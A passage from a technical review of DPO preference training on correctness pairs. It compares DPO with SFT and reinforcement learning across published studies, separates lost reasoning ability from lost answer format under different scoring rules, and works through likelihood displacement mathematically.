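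SimPO's poor results may reflect its settings more than the method itself. Li used a beta of 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues used a beta of 2 or more. At Li's settings, the chosen response meets the target only if its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected response's, which makes its typical token 148 times as probable.

### What the strict rule hides

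Before training, the 3B model could solve most of the problems but rarely wrote the answer in the required form. It scored 10.7%, the lowest of the four models, but 62.9% under a more flexible rule that allows the number to appear anywhere in the response.

Whether the training helped depends on the scoring rule. In the run for which Li reports both scores, DPO raised the 3B model's strict score from 10.7% to 16.5% but lowered its flexible score from 62.9% to 42.9%. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% and lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. Li discusses the base model's formatting problem but counts the changes from SFT and DPO as improvements, even though the flexible score fell by about 20 points in both cases. Since SFT lowered the flexible score nearly as much as DPO did, the preference loss can't be the only cause of the drop.

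The matching rule also affects the reversal at 7B. Flexible matching takes the last number in the response, so a model that keeps writing after its answer can pass the strict test and fail this one. Under flexible matching, SimPO drops from first place to fourth of five, with 81.0%, and its lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7. DPO beats SFT under both rules and ranks first under the flexible one, with 85.0%, 4.7 points above SFT. Li gives no flexible score for the 7B model before training, so part of the gain over the starting point could come from better formatting.

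Li attributes the reversal to model size because LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3B (16.0% and 14.4% for DPO, 18.0% and 18.4% for SFT). This is a poor control, since the strict score at 3B mostly reflects formatting. Nobody trained all the weights of the 7B model, so the effects of size and training method still can't be separated.

A bug in the training code adds to the uncertainty. Li found that the code ignored the random seed for SFT and the preference methods, so supposedly separate runs were identical. Repeating the 1.5B runs with working seeds lowered DPO from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO from 43.4% to 38.7%, although the ranking of the methods did not change. The 7B runs were not repeated with working seeds, so their scores amount to one run per method.

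The differences between methods also appeared mainly on problems similar to the training problems. At 1.5B, five methods whose GSM8K scores spanned 19.3 points scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, which is less than the sampling error on its 5,000 test problems. A method's rank on GSM8K therefore did not predict its rank on harder mathematics. On three tests of science and common sense, the methods' averages stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's, so training on correctness pairs did not harm those general abilities.

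### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Ordinary DPO falls short of reinforcement learning because developers collect the pairs only once, before training. As the model changes, the pairs still contain its earlier answers, including mistakes it no longer makes. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the model write new answers throughout training.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the age of the pairs from the loss. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition-style problems from a collection called NuminaMath. For each problem the model wrote several solutions, an answer matcher sorted them into correct and incorrect, and the researchers picked one of each at random. Between runs they changed how often the copy of the model that wrote the solutions received the latest weights. On Math500, a 500-problem subset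 of MATH, the results were:

| Training | Source of new solutions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| DPO | The starting model throughout | 53.7 |
| DPO | A copy refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 |
| DPO | The current model at every update | 58.7 |
| GRPO | The current model at every update | 58.1 |

DPO with fixed pairs scored 6.3 points above the starting model and 4.4 below GRPO. With fresh pairs, DPO matched GRPO, even when the pairs were refreshed only every 100 updates. The pattern was the same on two other mathematics tests. This is strong evidence that old data, rather than the use of pairs, caused the shortfall for this model. Lanchantin and colleagues did not include SFT in this comparison.

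Repeated rounds of DPO bring in newer data more slowly. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way averaged 42.1%, 46.2% and then 47.8% on mathematics tests over three rounds. A model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning averaged 45.7%. The DPO runs included the paper's own additions to training, so the scores show what is possible with pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, not what plain DPO achieves. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) also reports large gains from repeated rounds on such pairs, but its loss includes an extra likelihood term.

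### Smaller gains and mixed results

Fixed pairs can still help. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, sampled up to five solutions to each of 2,000 GSM8K problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and paired correct with incorrect ones. One pass of DPO with LoRA on these pairs raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%. They tested both models on only 350 problems, so the gain is 12 extra correct answers and could be due to chance.

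In the same experiment, preference training may have made the model worse at recognizing its own errors. When Nikazad and Ramanujan asked each model to check its own answers, the original model flagged 40 of its 59 wrong answers as errors, and the trained model flagged 21 of its 47. They suggest that preference training makes a model more confident in whatever it writes. A second model, trained only on pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts, also became less likely to flag its own errors, while its accuracy barely changed.

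In *InfiAlign* (2025), Cai, Lu and colleagues took the chosen solutions from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the rejected ones from the trained model's own errors. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 92,000 or 165,000 examples, then ran DPO on 9,000 or 10,000 pairs in mathematics, code and science. The figures are percentages before and after DPO.

| Test | 92,000-example model | 165,000-example model |
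|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.5 → 61.0 | 63.8 → 61.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.4 → 44.1 | 42.2 → 47.5 |
| MATH500 | 92.4 → 92.0 | 92.7 → 93.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.1 → 34.5 | 36.2 → 35.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48.5 → 48.2 | 53.6 → 51.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 53.5 → 49.9 | 56.7 → 54.0 |
| Average | 54.7 → 54.9 | 57.5 → 57.2 |

*InfiAlign* claims in its abstract an average gain of 3.89% on the two AIME tests, which are American school competition exams, but its table gives 2.6 points for one model and 1.4 for the other. Each exam has only 30 problems, and the larger gain falls on a different year for each model. The decline on MMLU-Pro is better established, because it appears in both models and the test has about 12,000 questions. DPO here seems to have reduced general knowledge somewhat while producing a modest and uncertain gain in mathematics.

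In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) had each model write several solutions to a coding task and ran them against tests. They then paired a program that passed, as the chosen response, with one that failed, as the rejected response. They used five models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. They trained every version with SFT on the chosen programs and then with DPO on the pairs, so the effect of each stage can be seen separately.

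On HumanEval's 164 problems, the pretrained Llama-3-8B improved from 61 solved to 77 after SFT and 87 after DPO. The instruction-tuned version fell from 100 to 95 and then 92. Of all ten versions, four finished with a higher score than they started with, four with a lower score and two with the same score. DPO raised the score from the SFT stage in five versions and lowered it in four, all instruction-tuned. Most of these changes were only a few problems. The pretrained Llama-3-8B, which made the large gain, had never learned to follow instructions, and after both stages it still solved fewer problems than the instruction-tuned version had at the start.

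More recent models have also improved. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained Qwen models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to translate problems into logical constraints and call a solver, a program that checks whether the constraints can all hold at once. The chosen responses reached the right answer with valid formal support. The rejected ones either had the wrong answer or supported the right answer weakly, so the pairs reflect the quality of the support as well as correctness. Across 37 benchmarks, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 96.0% with SFT, then to 97.0% with DPO. The 27B model started at 99.1%, fell slightly after SFT and reached 99.5% after DPO.

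DPO beat SFT at every model size in that study, but the DPO models had also trained for longer, because DPO came after SFT. To measure the effect of the extra training, Ganguly and colleagues gave the 4B model more SFT, using the same amount of compute as DPO. On five hard benchmarks, SFT alone scored 58.5%, extra SFT 59.1% and DPO 60.3%, so about a third of DPO's small advantage in accuracy came from longer training. Extra SFT and DPO were level on how often all four attempts at a problem succeeded. Sivapiran and Uddin ran no such control, so some of the second-stage gains in their study may also come from longer training.

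### A collapse at 7 billion parameters

The worst results for plain DPO come from *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which used it as a baseline. The four models tested had already been heavily fine-tuned on synthetic mathematics solutions. The recipe samples 32 solutions per problem, and a scoring model picks the four best correct ones and the four worst incorrect ones. Pairing each correct solution with each incorrect one gives 16 pairs. They report a learning rate of 0.0000005, a beta of 0.05 and one pass over the data. The table shows percentages before and after plain DPO.

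| Starting model | GSM8K | MATH | AddSub |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 → 70.7 | 28.2 → 24.8 | 86.6 → 53.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 → 62.3 | 32.6 → 23.4 | 88.4 → 60.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 → 87.3 | 51.7 → 51.7 | 87.6 → 86.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 → 27.3 | 53.9 → 20.0 | 92.7 → 25.6 |

Three of the four models scored lower after DPO than before it, with Qwen2 falling 61 points on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues attribute the drops to DPO rewarding or penalising a whole solution at once. Their alternative weights each step by its estimated chance of belonging to a correct solution. It raised all four models' GSM8K scores by 1.0 to 3.7 points, so the training problems were evidently usable.

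AddSub does not fit this explanation well. It consists of simple addition and subtraction problems that take few steps, so its scores should have fallen least if DPO had mainly damaged long chains of reasoning. Instead, the Mistral model lost 33.2 points on AddSub and only 7.0 on GSM8K, and the Llama model lost 28.4 on AddSub and 16.2 on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues print no responses from the DPO models, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the models made arithmetic errors, rambled or failed to state an answer that the scoring program could find.

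Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the model that collapsed, did not collapse when trained on pairs of whole solutions. *MDPO* (2025) reports that its GSM8K accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.5%. SFT, like DPO, can also leave a model performing worse than it did before training. In *ScRPO* (2025), DPO lowered the AIME 2024 score of a 1.5B reasoning model distilled from a stronger one by 4.5 points, and SFT lowered its score on AMC, another competition test, by 5.9 points.

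### What separates the failures from the successes

The table sorts the main results by the three meanings. Each figure is DPO's accuracy minus that of the comparison model, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Against the start | Against SFT | Against reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5B | +17.9 | −5.3 | −8.9 |
| Li, 3B, flexible matching | −20.0 | −1.4 | not run |
| Li, 7B | +8.0 | +7.4 | not run |
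| Lanchantin and colleagues, fixed pairs | +6.3 | not run | −4.4 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, fresh pairs | +11.3 | not run | +0.6 |
| Nikazad and Ramanujan | +3.5 | not run | not run |
| Cai and colleagues, two averages | +0.2, −0.3 | not run | not run |
| Sivapiran and Uddin, Llama-3-8B pretrained | +15.8 | +6.1 | not run |
| Sivapiran and Uddin, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −4.9 | −1.8 | not run |
| Ganguly and colleagues, 4B | +11.4 | +1.0 | not run |
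| Xu and colleagues, DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | not run | not run |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2 | −61.0 | not run | not run |

Neither model size nor room for improvement explains why these results differ. Li's 7B model gained from DPO, while Xu and colleagues' Qwen2 model, also 7B, collapsed. Qwen2 and DeepSeekMath started within two points of each other on GSM8K and ended 60 points apart.

Training a model on its own solutions is not enough to prevent a collapse. Xu and colleagues used Qwen2-7B-SFT to write the solutions that trained their scoring model, but they do not say which model wrote the solutions in the preference pairs. Qwen2 would have trained on its own solutions whether it wrote them for all four models or each model wrote its own. However, those solutions came from Qwen2's starting version and became outdated as training changed the model. Lanchantin and colleagues showed that refreshing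 the pairs helps a model that was already improving, but nobody in this group of studies tried it on a model that was collapsing.

The similarity of the two solutions could also matter. Step-DPO, an earlier method that Xu and colleagues also tested, keeps the correct opening of a solution in the prompt and compares only a correct and an incorrect next step. It left Qwen2 at 88.4% on GSM8K. Its inventors argue that rejecting a whole solution also penalises the correct steps before the error. That can happen only where the two solutions are worded differently, because an identical opening has the same probability in both and cancels out of the margin. The difference in outcome is therefore consistent with harm from dissimilar pairs, but Step-DPO also trains on far less text per pair, which could also explain it. Cai and colleagues saw no collapse, even though their chosen and rejected solutions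 came from different models and were probably the least alike.

The learning rate alone cannot explain the contrast. Cai and colleagues used the same rate as Xu and colleagues did in *Full-Step-DPO*, and Nikazad and Ramanujan used one 20 times higher, although LoRA changes so few weights that its rates aren't directly comparable. Other settings in *Full-Step-DPO* allowed training to change the model more. Its beta was 0.05, half the 0.1 used in the other two studies, which lets the log-probabilities move twice as far for the same margin. It also drew on about 10,000 problems, and 16 pairs for each would make up to 160,000 pairs, with every solution appearing in four of them. Nikazad and Ramanujan trained on about 1,900 pairs.

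Xu and colleagues trained four models with the same reported settings, yet one improved slightly while another collapsed. Meng and colleagues saw a similar split on chat pairs, where a learning rate that lowered Llama's GSM8K score by about 20 points did not hurt Gemma's. A setting that is mild for one model can evidently be destructive for another. Lowering the learning rate on the same correctness pairs would directly test whether the rate caused Qwen2's collapse, but Xu and colleagues report only one rate.

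## Lost ability and lost answer format

A model's score on a task with one correct answer can fall because the model no longer finds the answer, or because it finds the answer but states it in a form that the scoring program rejects. Either could explain the collapse of Xu and colleagues' Qwen2 model. A clearer prompt or a better scoring program can often recover a badly formatted answer, but neither helps much if the model has become worse at the task.

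As long as the program never accepts a wrong answer, the score is a product:

$$\text{score}=\text{share of problems solved}\times\text{share of correct answers the program recognises}$$

A model that solves 80% of the problems and states 95% of its correct answers in the expected form scores 76%. If its score later drops to 38%, it may now solve only 40% of the problems, or it may still solve 80% but state fewer than half of its correct answers in that form.

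### Scoring the same answers twice

Researchers can separate the two causes by saving the model's responses and rescoring them under a more lenient rule. On GSM8K, they usually compare the two rules from Li's study. Strict matching looks for a fixed phrase or marker, such as "The answer is", while flexible extraction takes the last number in the response. If training lowers the strict score but not the flexible one, the likely cause is the answer format.

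Many comparisons show both lost ability and lost answer format. *zip2zip++* (2026) describes a way of packing text into fewer tokens, which changes how a model writes. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the method lowered the strict GSM8K score from 37% to 22% and the more lenient flexible score from 75% to 68%. Formatting therefore accounted for about half of the 15-point drop in the strict score, and the flexible score still fell by 7 points.

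Flexible extraction, which takes the last number in a response, also makes mistakes. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that this number may be an intermediate result or unrelated to the answer. In an example from *vSkipper* (2026), a model wrote the answer, 594, and then added "Confidence: 95%", so the rule took 95 as the answer. In the same comparison, the strict rule failed on a fifth of the base model's responses. As a result, the modified model appeared 5.3 points better than its base model under the strict rule and 5.5 points worse under the flexible one. *vSkipper* therefore uses the strict result where there is one and the last number otherwise.

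Human readers can check both rules. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), annotators picked out the final answers by hand. Claude 3 Opus scored 95.5% on GSM8K by their reading and 80.2% by the automatic last-number rule. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.2% by their reading and 89.8% by the automatic rule, which put it almost ten points ahead of Claude 3 Opus even though their hand-graded scores were nearly equal.

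Format can also inflate a gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared 7B models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points under scoring rules copied from public software. It shrank to 4.0 points when Lyu scored the models before and after training with a single rule that accepted an answer either in a LaTeX box or in the running text. Most of the original gain came from the models learning to put their answers in the box, where the public rules search first. The same mechanism would produce an apparent loss if training led a model to stop using the box.

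This effect varies widely in size. Format accounted for 82% of the gain in Lyu's four pairs of 7B models but only 2% in a 32B pair. On GSM8K and MATH problems, it accounted for almost none of the gain under the rules that accept only boxed answers, because the models already boxed nearly all their answers. Lyu's own rule can also miss answers, so Lyu checked how often it found one and left out comparisons in which it missed too many from either model.

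A different kind of control changes the training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compares models rewarded for confidence in their own answers with copies rewarded only for using the right format. The confidence reward generally led to higher scores, so format alone could not explain those gains. In some cases, however, the format reward did as well or slightly better.

### Standard forms and the probability of the correct answer

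Even when the scoring program finds the model's answer, it may mark a correct answer wrong. Canonicalized scoring converts the model's answer and the reference answer to a standard form before comparing them, so that 1/3 matches 0.333333. Hugging Face switched to a program that does this and also finds answers more reliably, then re-evaluated 3,751 models on 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average model was credited with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 points, and that scores for Qwen models more than doubled.

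The old program could make further training look harmful. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a post on the leaderboard's forum, ChuckMcSneed pointed out that this instruction-tuned model scored much lower on MATH than its base model. The leaderboard's staff replied that the model did not end its answers with the required sentence, and that the program gave no credit for correct answers without it.

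A third method needs no written response, so a scoring program has no output to misread. Researchers give the model a question and its correct answer, called the gold answer, and measure the log-probability of that answer before and after training. But the gold answer is a specific string, so its probability also depends on format. If training shifts probability from "Item 1" to "1", the log-probability of "Item 1" falls even though the model can still identify the correct section.

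Comparing the right answer with wrong answers in the same format helps to distinguish lost ability from a lost answer format. If only the format has become less likely, the right and wrong answers should fall in probability by about the same amount. If the model has become worse at telling them apart, the right answer should fall more.

### Three exact-format tasks

In November 2026, Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, reported a study that combined canonicalized scoring with gold log-probabilities. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, and the tasks concerned documents that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission:

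- In extraction, the model reads a passage and returns the company's ticker symbol, the section and the filing date in JSON, a structured text format.
- In the tool-call task, it writes a JSON command that names one of eight tools and its arguments.
- In routing, it replies with one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

Yuan first fine-tuned the model on 862 examples written by GPT-4o-mini, then ran preference training on 549 of 647 pairs and held back the other 98. In 447 of the 647 pairs, the chosen response was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shorter version without the figures, dates and section references. In the other 200, the chosen response called the right tool, and the rejected one called a random wrong tool with the same arguments. No pair involved extraction or routing. The loss was DPO with log-probabilities averaged per token, plus an anchoring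 term. Yuan ran the training with eight random seeds.

An ordinary significance test cannot show that an ability has survived, because a small or noisy experiment may miss a real loss. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the score has changed by at least 5 points unless the data rule this out. A task passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and +5 points. Yuan required this both for variation between seeds and for variation between test items, and also required at least seven of the eight seeds to stay within 5 points.

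Yuan set these criteria before running six of the eight seeds. The other two seeds were repeats of pilot runs whose results Yuan already knew, but excluding them does not change any verdict. The plan has no independent timestamp because Yuan did not publish the files until October 2026.

Each task had 160 test items. The scores are percentages after canonicalization, averaged over the seeds, and the interval reflects variation between items.

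| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval | Change in gold log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.55 | −1.8 to +0.9 | −0.15 |
| Tool calls | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.52 | −5.3 to −2.0 | −1.04 |
| Routing | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.16 | −34.9 to −25.5 | −1.47 |

Only extraction passed the test. Tool calls narrowly failed, and most of the small loss there came from lost ability. Across the eight runs, 45 right answers became wrong. Of these, 35 had the wrong ticker, 7 used the wrong tool and only 3 broke the format.

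### A false collapse and a real one

Midway through training, when the margin reached about 3, the model still extracted almost every answer correctly, but it had started to write "1" where the reference answer was "Item 1", and "7A" for "Item 7A". The average score was 98.8% with canonicalized answers but 61.6% under strict scoring, which on its own would have suggested that extraction had collapsed. These variants made up 37% of the answers at that point and 9% at the end.

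Yuan found the problem in a pilot run, wrote the canonicalization rule in response and froze it before the main runs. The rule makes sense for testing whether the model can identify the section. For software that needs the exact text "Item 1", more than a third of the answers would still have been unusable.

The log-probabilities support the canonicalized score. Over training, the log-probability of the gold answers fell by 0.15 per token, while that of wrong answers in the same format, with a different section or ticker, fell by an average of 0.40. With all eight seeds, the correct answers became slightly less probable, but their lead over the wrong ones grew.

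Routing was different. The table shows the percentage of routing answers that gave the correct label, a label outside the five allowed, or an allowed label that was wrong for the question.

| Point in training | Margin | Correct | Invalid label | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 0.75 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| Margin of about 1 | 1.09 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| Margin of about 3 | 3.12 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
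| Margin of about 5 | 5.13 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| Step 180 (end) | 6.73 | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

Invalid labels rose sharply and then partly fell back, which explains the slight recovery in accuracy. Wrong choices increased throughout. Before preference training, the two kinds of error totaled 6.3%, so wrong choices must have risen by at least 19.5 points. That increase makes up about two-thirds or more of the total loss, and no change to the scoring program would recover it.

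Even the invalid labels probably reflect more than formatting errors. The model produced labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which have the right style but do not correspond to any of the five categories. Restricting the output to the five valid labels would have shown which one the model gave the highest probability, but Yuan did not restrict it.

The loss also varied with the seed. Final routing accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%, so a single run could have shown a loss between 17 and 45 points.

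The log-probabilities of the correct answers rank the three tasks in the same order as the scores, but they do not predict how far each score fell. The log-probability of the correct tool calls fell by 1.04 per token, about 70% as much as that of the correct routing labels, yet tool-call accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. One reason is that Yuan had the model write the most probable token at each step, so a correct token could lose much of its probability without changing the answer, as long as it remained the most probable.

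Another reason may be numerical precision. Yuan measured these log-probabilities on the original 16-bit model, but the test answers came from a version compressed to 4 bits. In the compressed version, log-probability fell by 0.22 per token for the correct tool calls and by 1.59 for the routing labels, which fits the scores much better. These figures cover only the change from step 20 onwards, because Yuan had not recorded the starting values.

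It is unclear why routing suffered most. Yuan suggests that a one-label answer differs most in style from the long analyses that dominated the pairs. A lack of practice during preference training does not fully explain the result, because the pairs did not include extraction either, and extraction suffered less. However, at least half of the extraction items shared a company and section with a document used for one of the pairs, so familiar material may have protected extraction. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

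The results come from one small model, and LoRA changed only 0.034% of its parameters. The pairs were synthetic and easy to tell apart, unlike many pairs that people label. Yuan also ran no controls without the anchoring term or with only that term. The term trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses, most of which are long analyses, so it could have caused some of the damage to routing.

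### Choosing a model by its margin

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) describes it as standard practice to train a model with several values of beta and keep the version with the best preference margin. In January 2026, Pollanen tested whether this practice selects capable models. He trained the base versions of Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B using DPO with LoRA, with 13 values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the base model and lasted 200 steps.

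Pollanen measured ability with 14 probes, including three on logic and three on arithmetic. Each probe compares the log-probability per token of a right answer with that of a wrong one, and a positive score means the model favours the right answer. The model does not have to write anything, so there is no need to find its answer in a longer text.

In LLaMA-2, the preference margin and the average logic score correlated at −0.91 across the 13 runs, so versions with larger margins tended to do worse on logic. In Mistral the correlation was +0.27, too weak to mean much with 13 runs. Choosing the Mistral version with the largest margin would still have been a mistake. That version, trained with a beta of 0.1, had a margin of 8.3 and a logic score of −0.38. The best logic score in the sweep, +0.16, came at a beta of 0.008, where the margin was 7.3.

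These averages come from only three logic probes. Mistral favoured the right answer to one at every beta, to another at none, and to the third only at a beta of 0.001. It therefore got the most answers right at 0.001, yet its average logic score was lowest there, at −0.65, because the average depends on how strongly the model favours each answer. The LLaMA-2 result also needs caution, because a correlation of −0.91 shows that a decline was consistent but does not measure its size, and Pollanen describes that model's logic scores as flat.

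Mistral's GSM8K accuracy peaked at a beta of 0.02, where its logic score was negative. Pollanen takes this as evidence that a benchmark can improve while reasoning gets worse, but the evidence is weak. Pollanen describes the logic score as strongly negative in the text, while the results table lists it as −0.02, the fourth-best of the 13 values.

Another GSM8K result from the sweep, Mistral's score of zero at a beta of 0.002, may be a case of lost format. Pollanen treated it as missing data. The arithmetic probes were close to their highest level at the same setting, so a failure to state or extract the answers seems more likely than a complete loss of arithmetic ability.

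Pollanen and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) both describe a larger beta as stronger pressure to satisfy the preferences. This reverses the usual reading, in which a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference model. If Pollanen's margins include beta as a factor, as in the DPO formula, the margin of 8.3 at a beta of 0.1 corresponds to a relative change of 83 in log-probability. The smallest margin, 1.4 at a beta of 0.0005, corresponds to a change of 2,800. The run with the smallest margin would then have changed the probabilities of its training responses the most, so margins are a poor way to compare runs with different betas.

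The same problem affects Pollanen's claim that a high beta does lasting damage. Mistral's logic score averaged +0.29 after 200 steps at a beta of 0.01, but −0.12 when those steps followed 200 steps at 0.02. The second schedule was twice as long, and Pollanen did not run 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could explain the difference.

A comparison at a fixed beta avoids this difficulty. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 161 pairs of better and worse actions by a customer-service agent. Two of the 16 settings Tang tried used the same beta and learning rate but different numbers of steps. With 150 steps instead of 100, the margin was higher (3.93 versus 2.83) and the model's average reward on banking tasks was lower (0.01 versus 0.072, out of 1). A third version, with a different beta and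 a higher learning rate, had a margin of 5.05 and did very badly on airline and retail tasks.

Tang found the log-probability of the chosen responses more informative. Relative to the reference model, it had risen by 0.03 in the first version and fallen by 0.28 and 1.16 in the other two. However, Tang tabulates only three of the 16 settings, and a model can lose accuracy even when this log-probability rises. In Yuan's study, it ended 0.05 per token above the reference model's, but routing accuracy fell by 30 points. Yuan's preference pairs contained no routing questions, so no statistic computed on those pairs could have measured the loss directly.

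## How a correct solution can lose probability while the loss improves

In case A of the clips problem, the correct solution became less likely while the DPO loss improved. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They formally define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses across the training pairs, but they also use the term for single pairs.

The lost probability has to go to other responses. Displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Razin and colleagues produced both kinds with very little training. Using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, they fine-tuned each model on the preferred reply, then ran DPO on a single prompt with two one-token replies. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99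 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs, and variants such as "yes" gained. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the opposite answer, "Yes", gained.

On tasks that require an exact format, even benign displacement can lower scores. A program that accepts only "Yes" will mark "yes" as wrong, just as strict scoring in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* rejected "1" when the expected answer was "Item 1".

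### After two solutions diverge

Let $d$ be the first position at which the two responses in a pair differ. The identical opening cancels, which leaves only the terms from that position on:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}=\sum_{k\ge d}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,k}\mid x,y_{w,<k})-\sum_{k\ge d}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,k}\mid x,y_{l,<k})$$

The reference model's terms cancel in the same way. In the clips problem, both solutions might begin by stating that Natalia sold 48 clips in April. The DPO loss doesn't directly depend on the probability of that shared opening, although updates driven by later tokens can still change it.

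Later steps do not cancel, even if they use the same words. Both solutions eventually add the two months together, but one does so after "24 clips in May" and the other after "96 clips in May". The loss pushes the probability of the shared words up in the first context and down in the second. Such overlap is common in mathematics. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that steps with the same meaning often recur across a model's solutions to one problem, at similar positions in both chosen and rejected solutions.

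The two pushes can only interfere if the model's predictions in different places depend on the same parameters. Before it computes probabilities, a model gives every token $z$ a score $s_z$, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits:

$$\pi_z=\frac{e^{s_z}}{\sum_{z'}e^{s_{z'}}}$$

If each context had its own independent logits, a DPO step on a pair could not lower the probability of the chosen response. At the first token where the two responses differ, $\log\pi_w-\log\pi_l$ equals $s_w-s_l$, because both tokens have the same softmax denominator. The step therefore raises the chosen token's logit by some amount $\delta$, lowers the rejected token's logit by $\delta$, and leaves the other logits unchanged. This makes the chosen token more likely, because its numerator grows by a factor of $e^\delta$ and the denominator grows by less. For a small step, its log-probability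 rises by $\delta(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)$. After that token, the two responses have no contexts in common, so the step only raises the logits of the chosen response's remaining tokens.

In a real model, the same network produces all the logits. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analysed two responses that differ in one token in the middle. They assumed that an update in one context carries over to the matching context in the other response, and that the model gives the shared later tokens higher probability after the chosen token than after the rejected one. Under those assumptions, one DPO step leaves the probabilities of the opening tokens unchanged, raises the probability of the chosen token and lowers the probability of every shared token after it.

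The later tokens lose probability because the rejected response pushes their logits down more than the chosen response pushes them up. Each push is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it is weak for a token the model already expects. If a shared token has a probability of 0.95 in the chosen response and 0.80 in the rejected one, the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.20. When both pushes act on the same logit, it falls. A longer shared ending contains more such tokens, and their total fall can outweigh the gain where the responses differ.

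Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, a very small model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the right label and the rejected one gave the wrong label. When the replies were just "Positive" and "Negative", training made the chosen response more likely. When both replies also included the word "sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and with "sentiment based on my judgement" its probability fell further. The two replies in each pair are much more alike than two ordinary solutions to a mathematics problem, so the test confirms the mechanism but does not show how strong it is in practice.

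### A worked example with one hidden number

The chosen response can lose probability even if it is a single token. A language model condenses the context into a hidden state vector $h$. It stores an unembedding vector $u_z$ for each token $z$, and the token's logit is the inner product of $h$ and $u_z$. A change in $h$ therefore moves the logits of all tokens at once.

In the smallest possible case, $h$ is a single number and the vocabulary has three tokens. Each logit is $u_z h+b_z$, where the constants $b_z$ set the starting probabilities. Suppose that training changes only $h$. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to $h$ is its unembedding minus the probability-weighted average of all unembeddings, which here is

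$$0.6\times1+0.1\times2+0.3\times(-1)=0.5$$

The derivatives are therefore 0.5 for the chosen token, 1.5 for the rejected one and −1.5 for the third. The margin's derivative has the same sign as $0.5-1.5=-1$, so training widens the margin by lowering $h$. The table shows the effect on each token.

| Token | Unembedding | Starting probability | Rate of change in log-probability | Probability once $h$ has fallen by 1 |
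|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1 | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.21 |
| Rejected | 2 | 0.10 | −1.5 | 0.01 |
| Other | −1 | 0.30 | +1.5 | 0.78 |

The chosen token starts out 6 times as likely as the rejected one and ends up about 16 times as likely, so the loss improves throughout. But the third token, which was not in the pair, becomes more likely than the chosen one, so a model that always writes its most probable token now writes the third. If the chosen token was the right number and the third was a wrong one, the model gets the problem wrong.

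This happens because the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings point in the same direction, and the rejected one is longer. Any change to $h$ that lowers the rejected token's logit therefore lowers the chosen token's logit too.

### When the chosen response falls

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They treated hidden states as parameters that training can change freely, and studied the limit of very small steps. For one prompt with single-token responses, the log-probability of the chosen token changes at the rate

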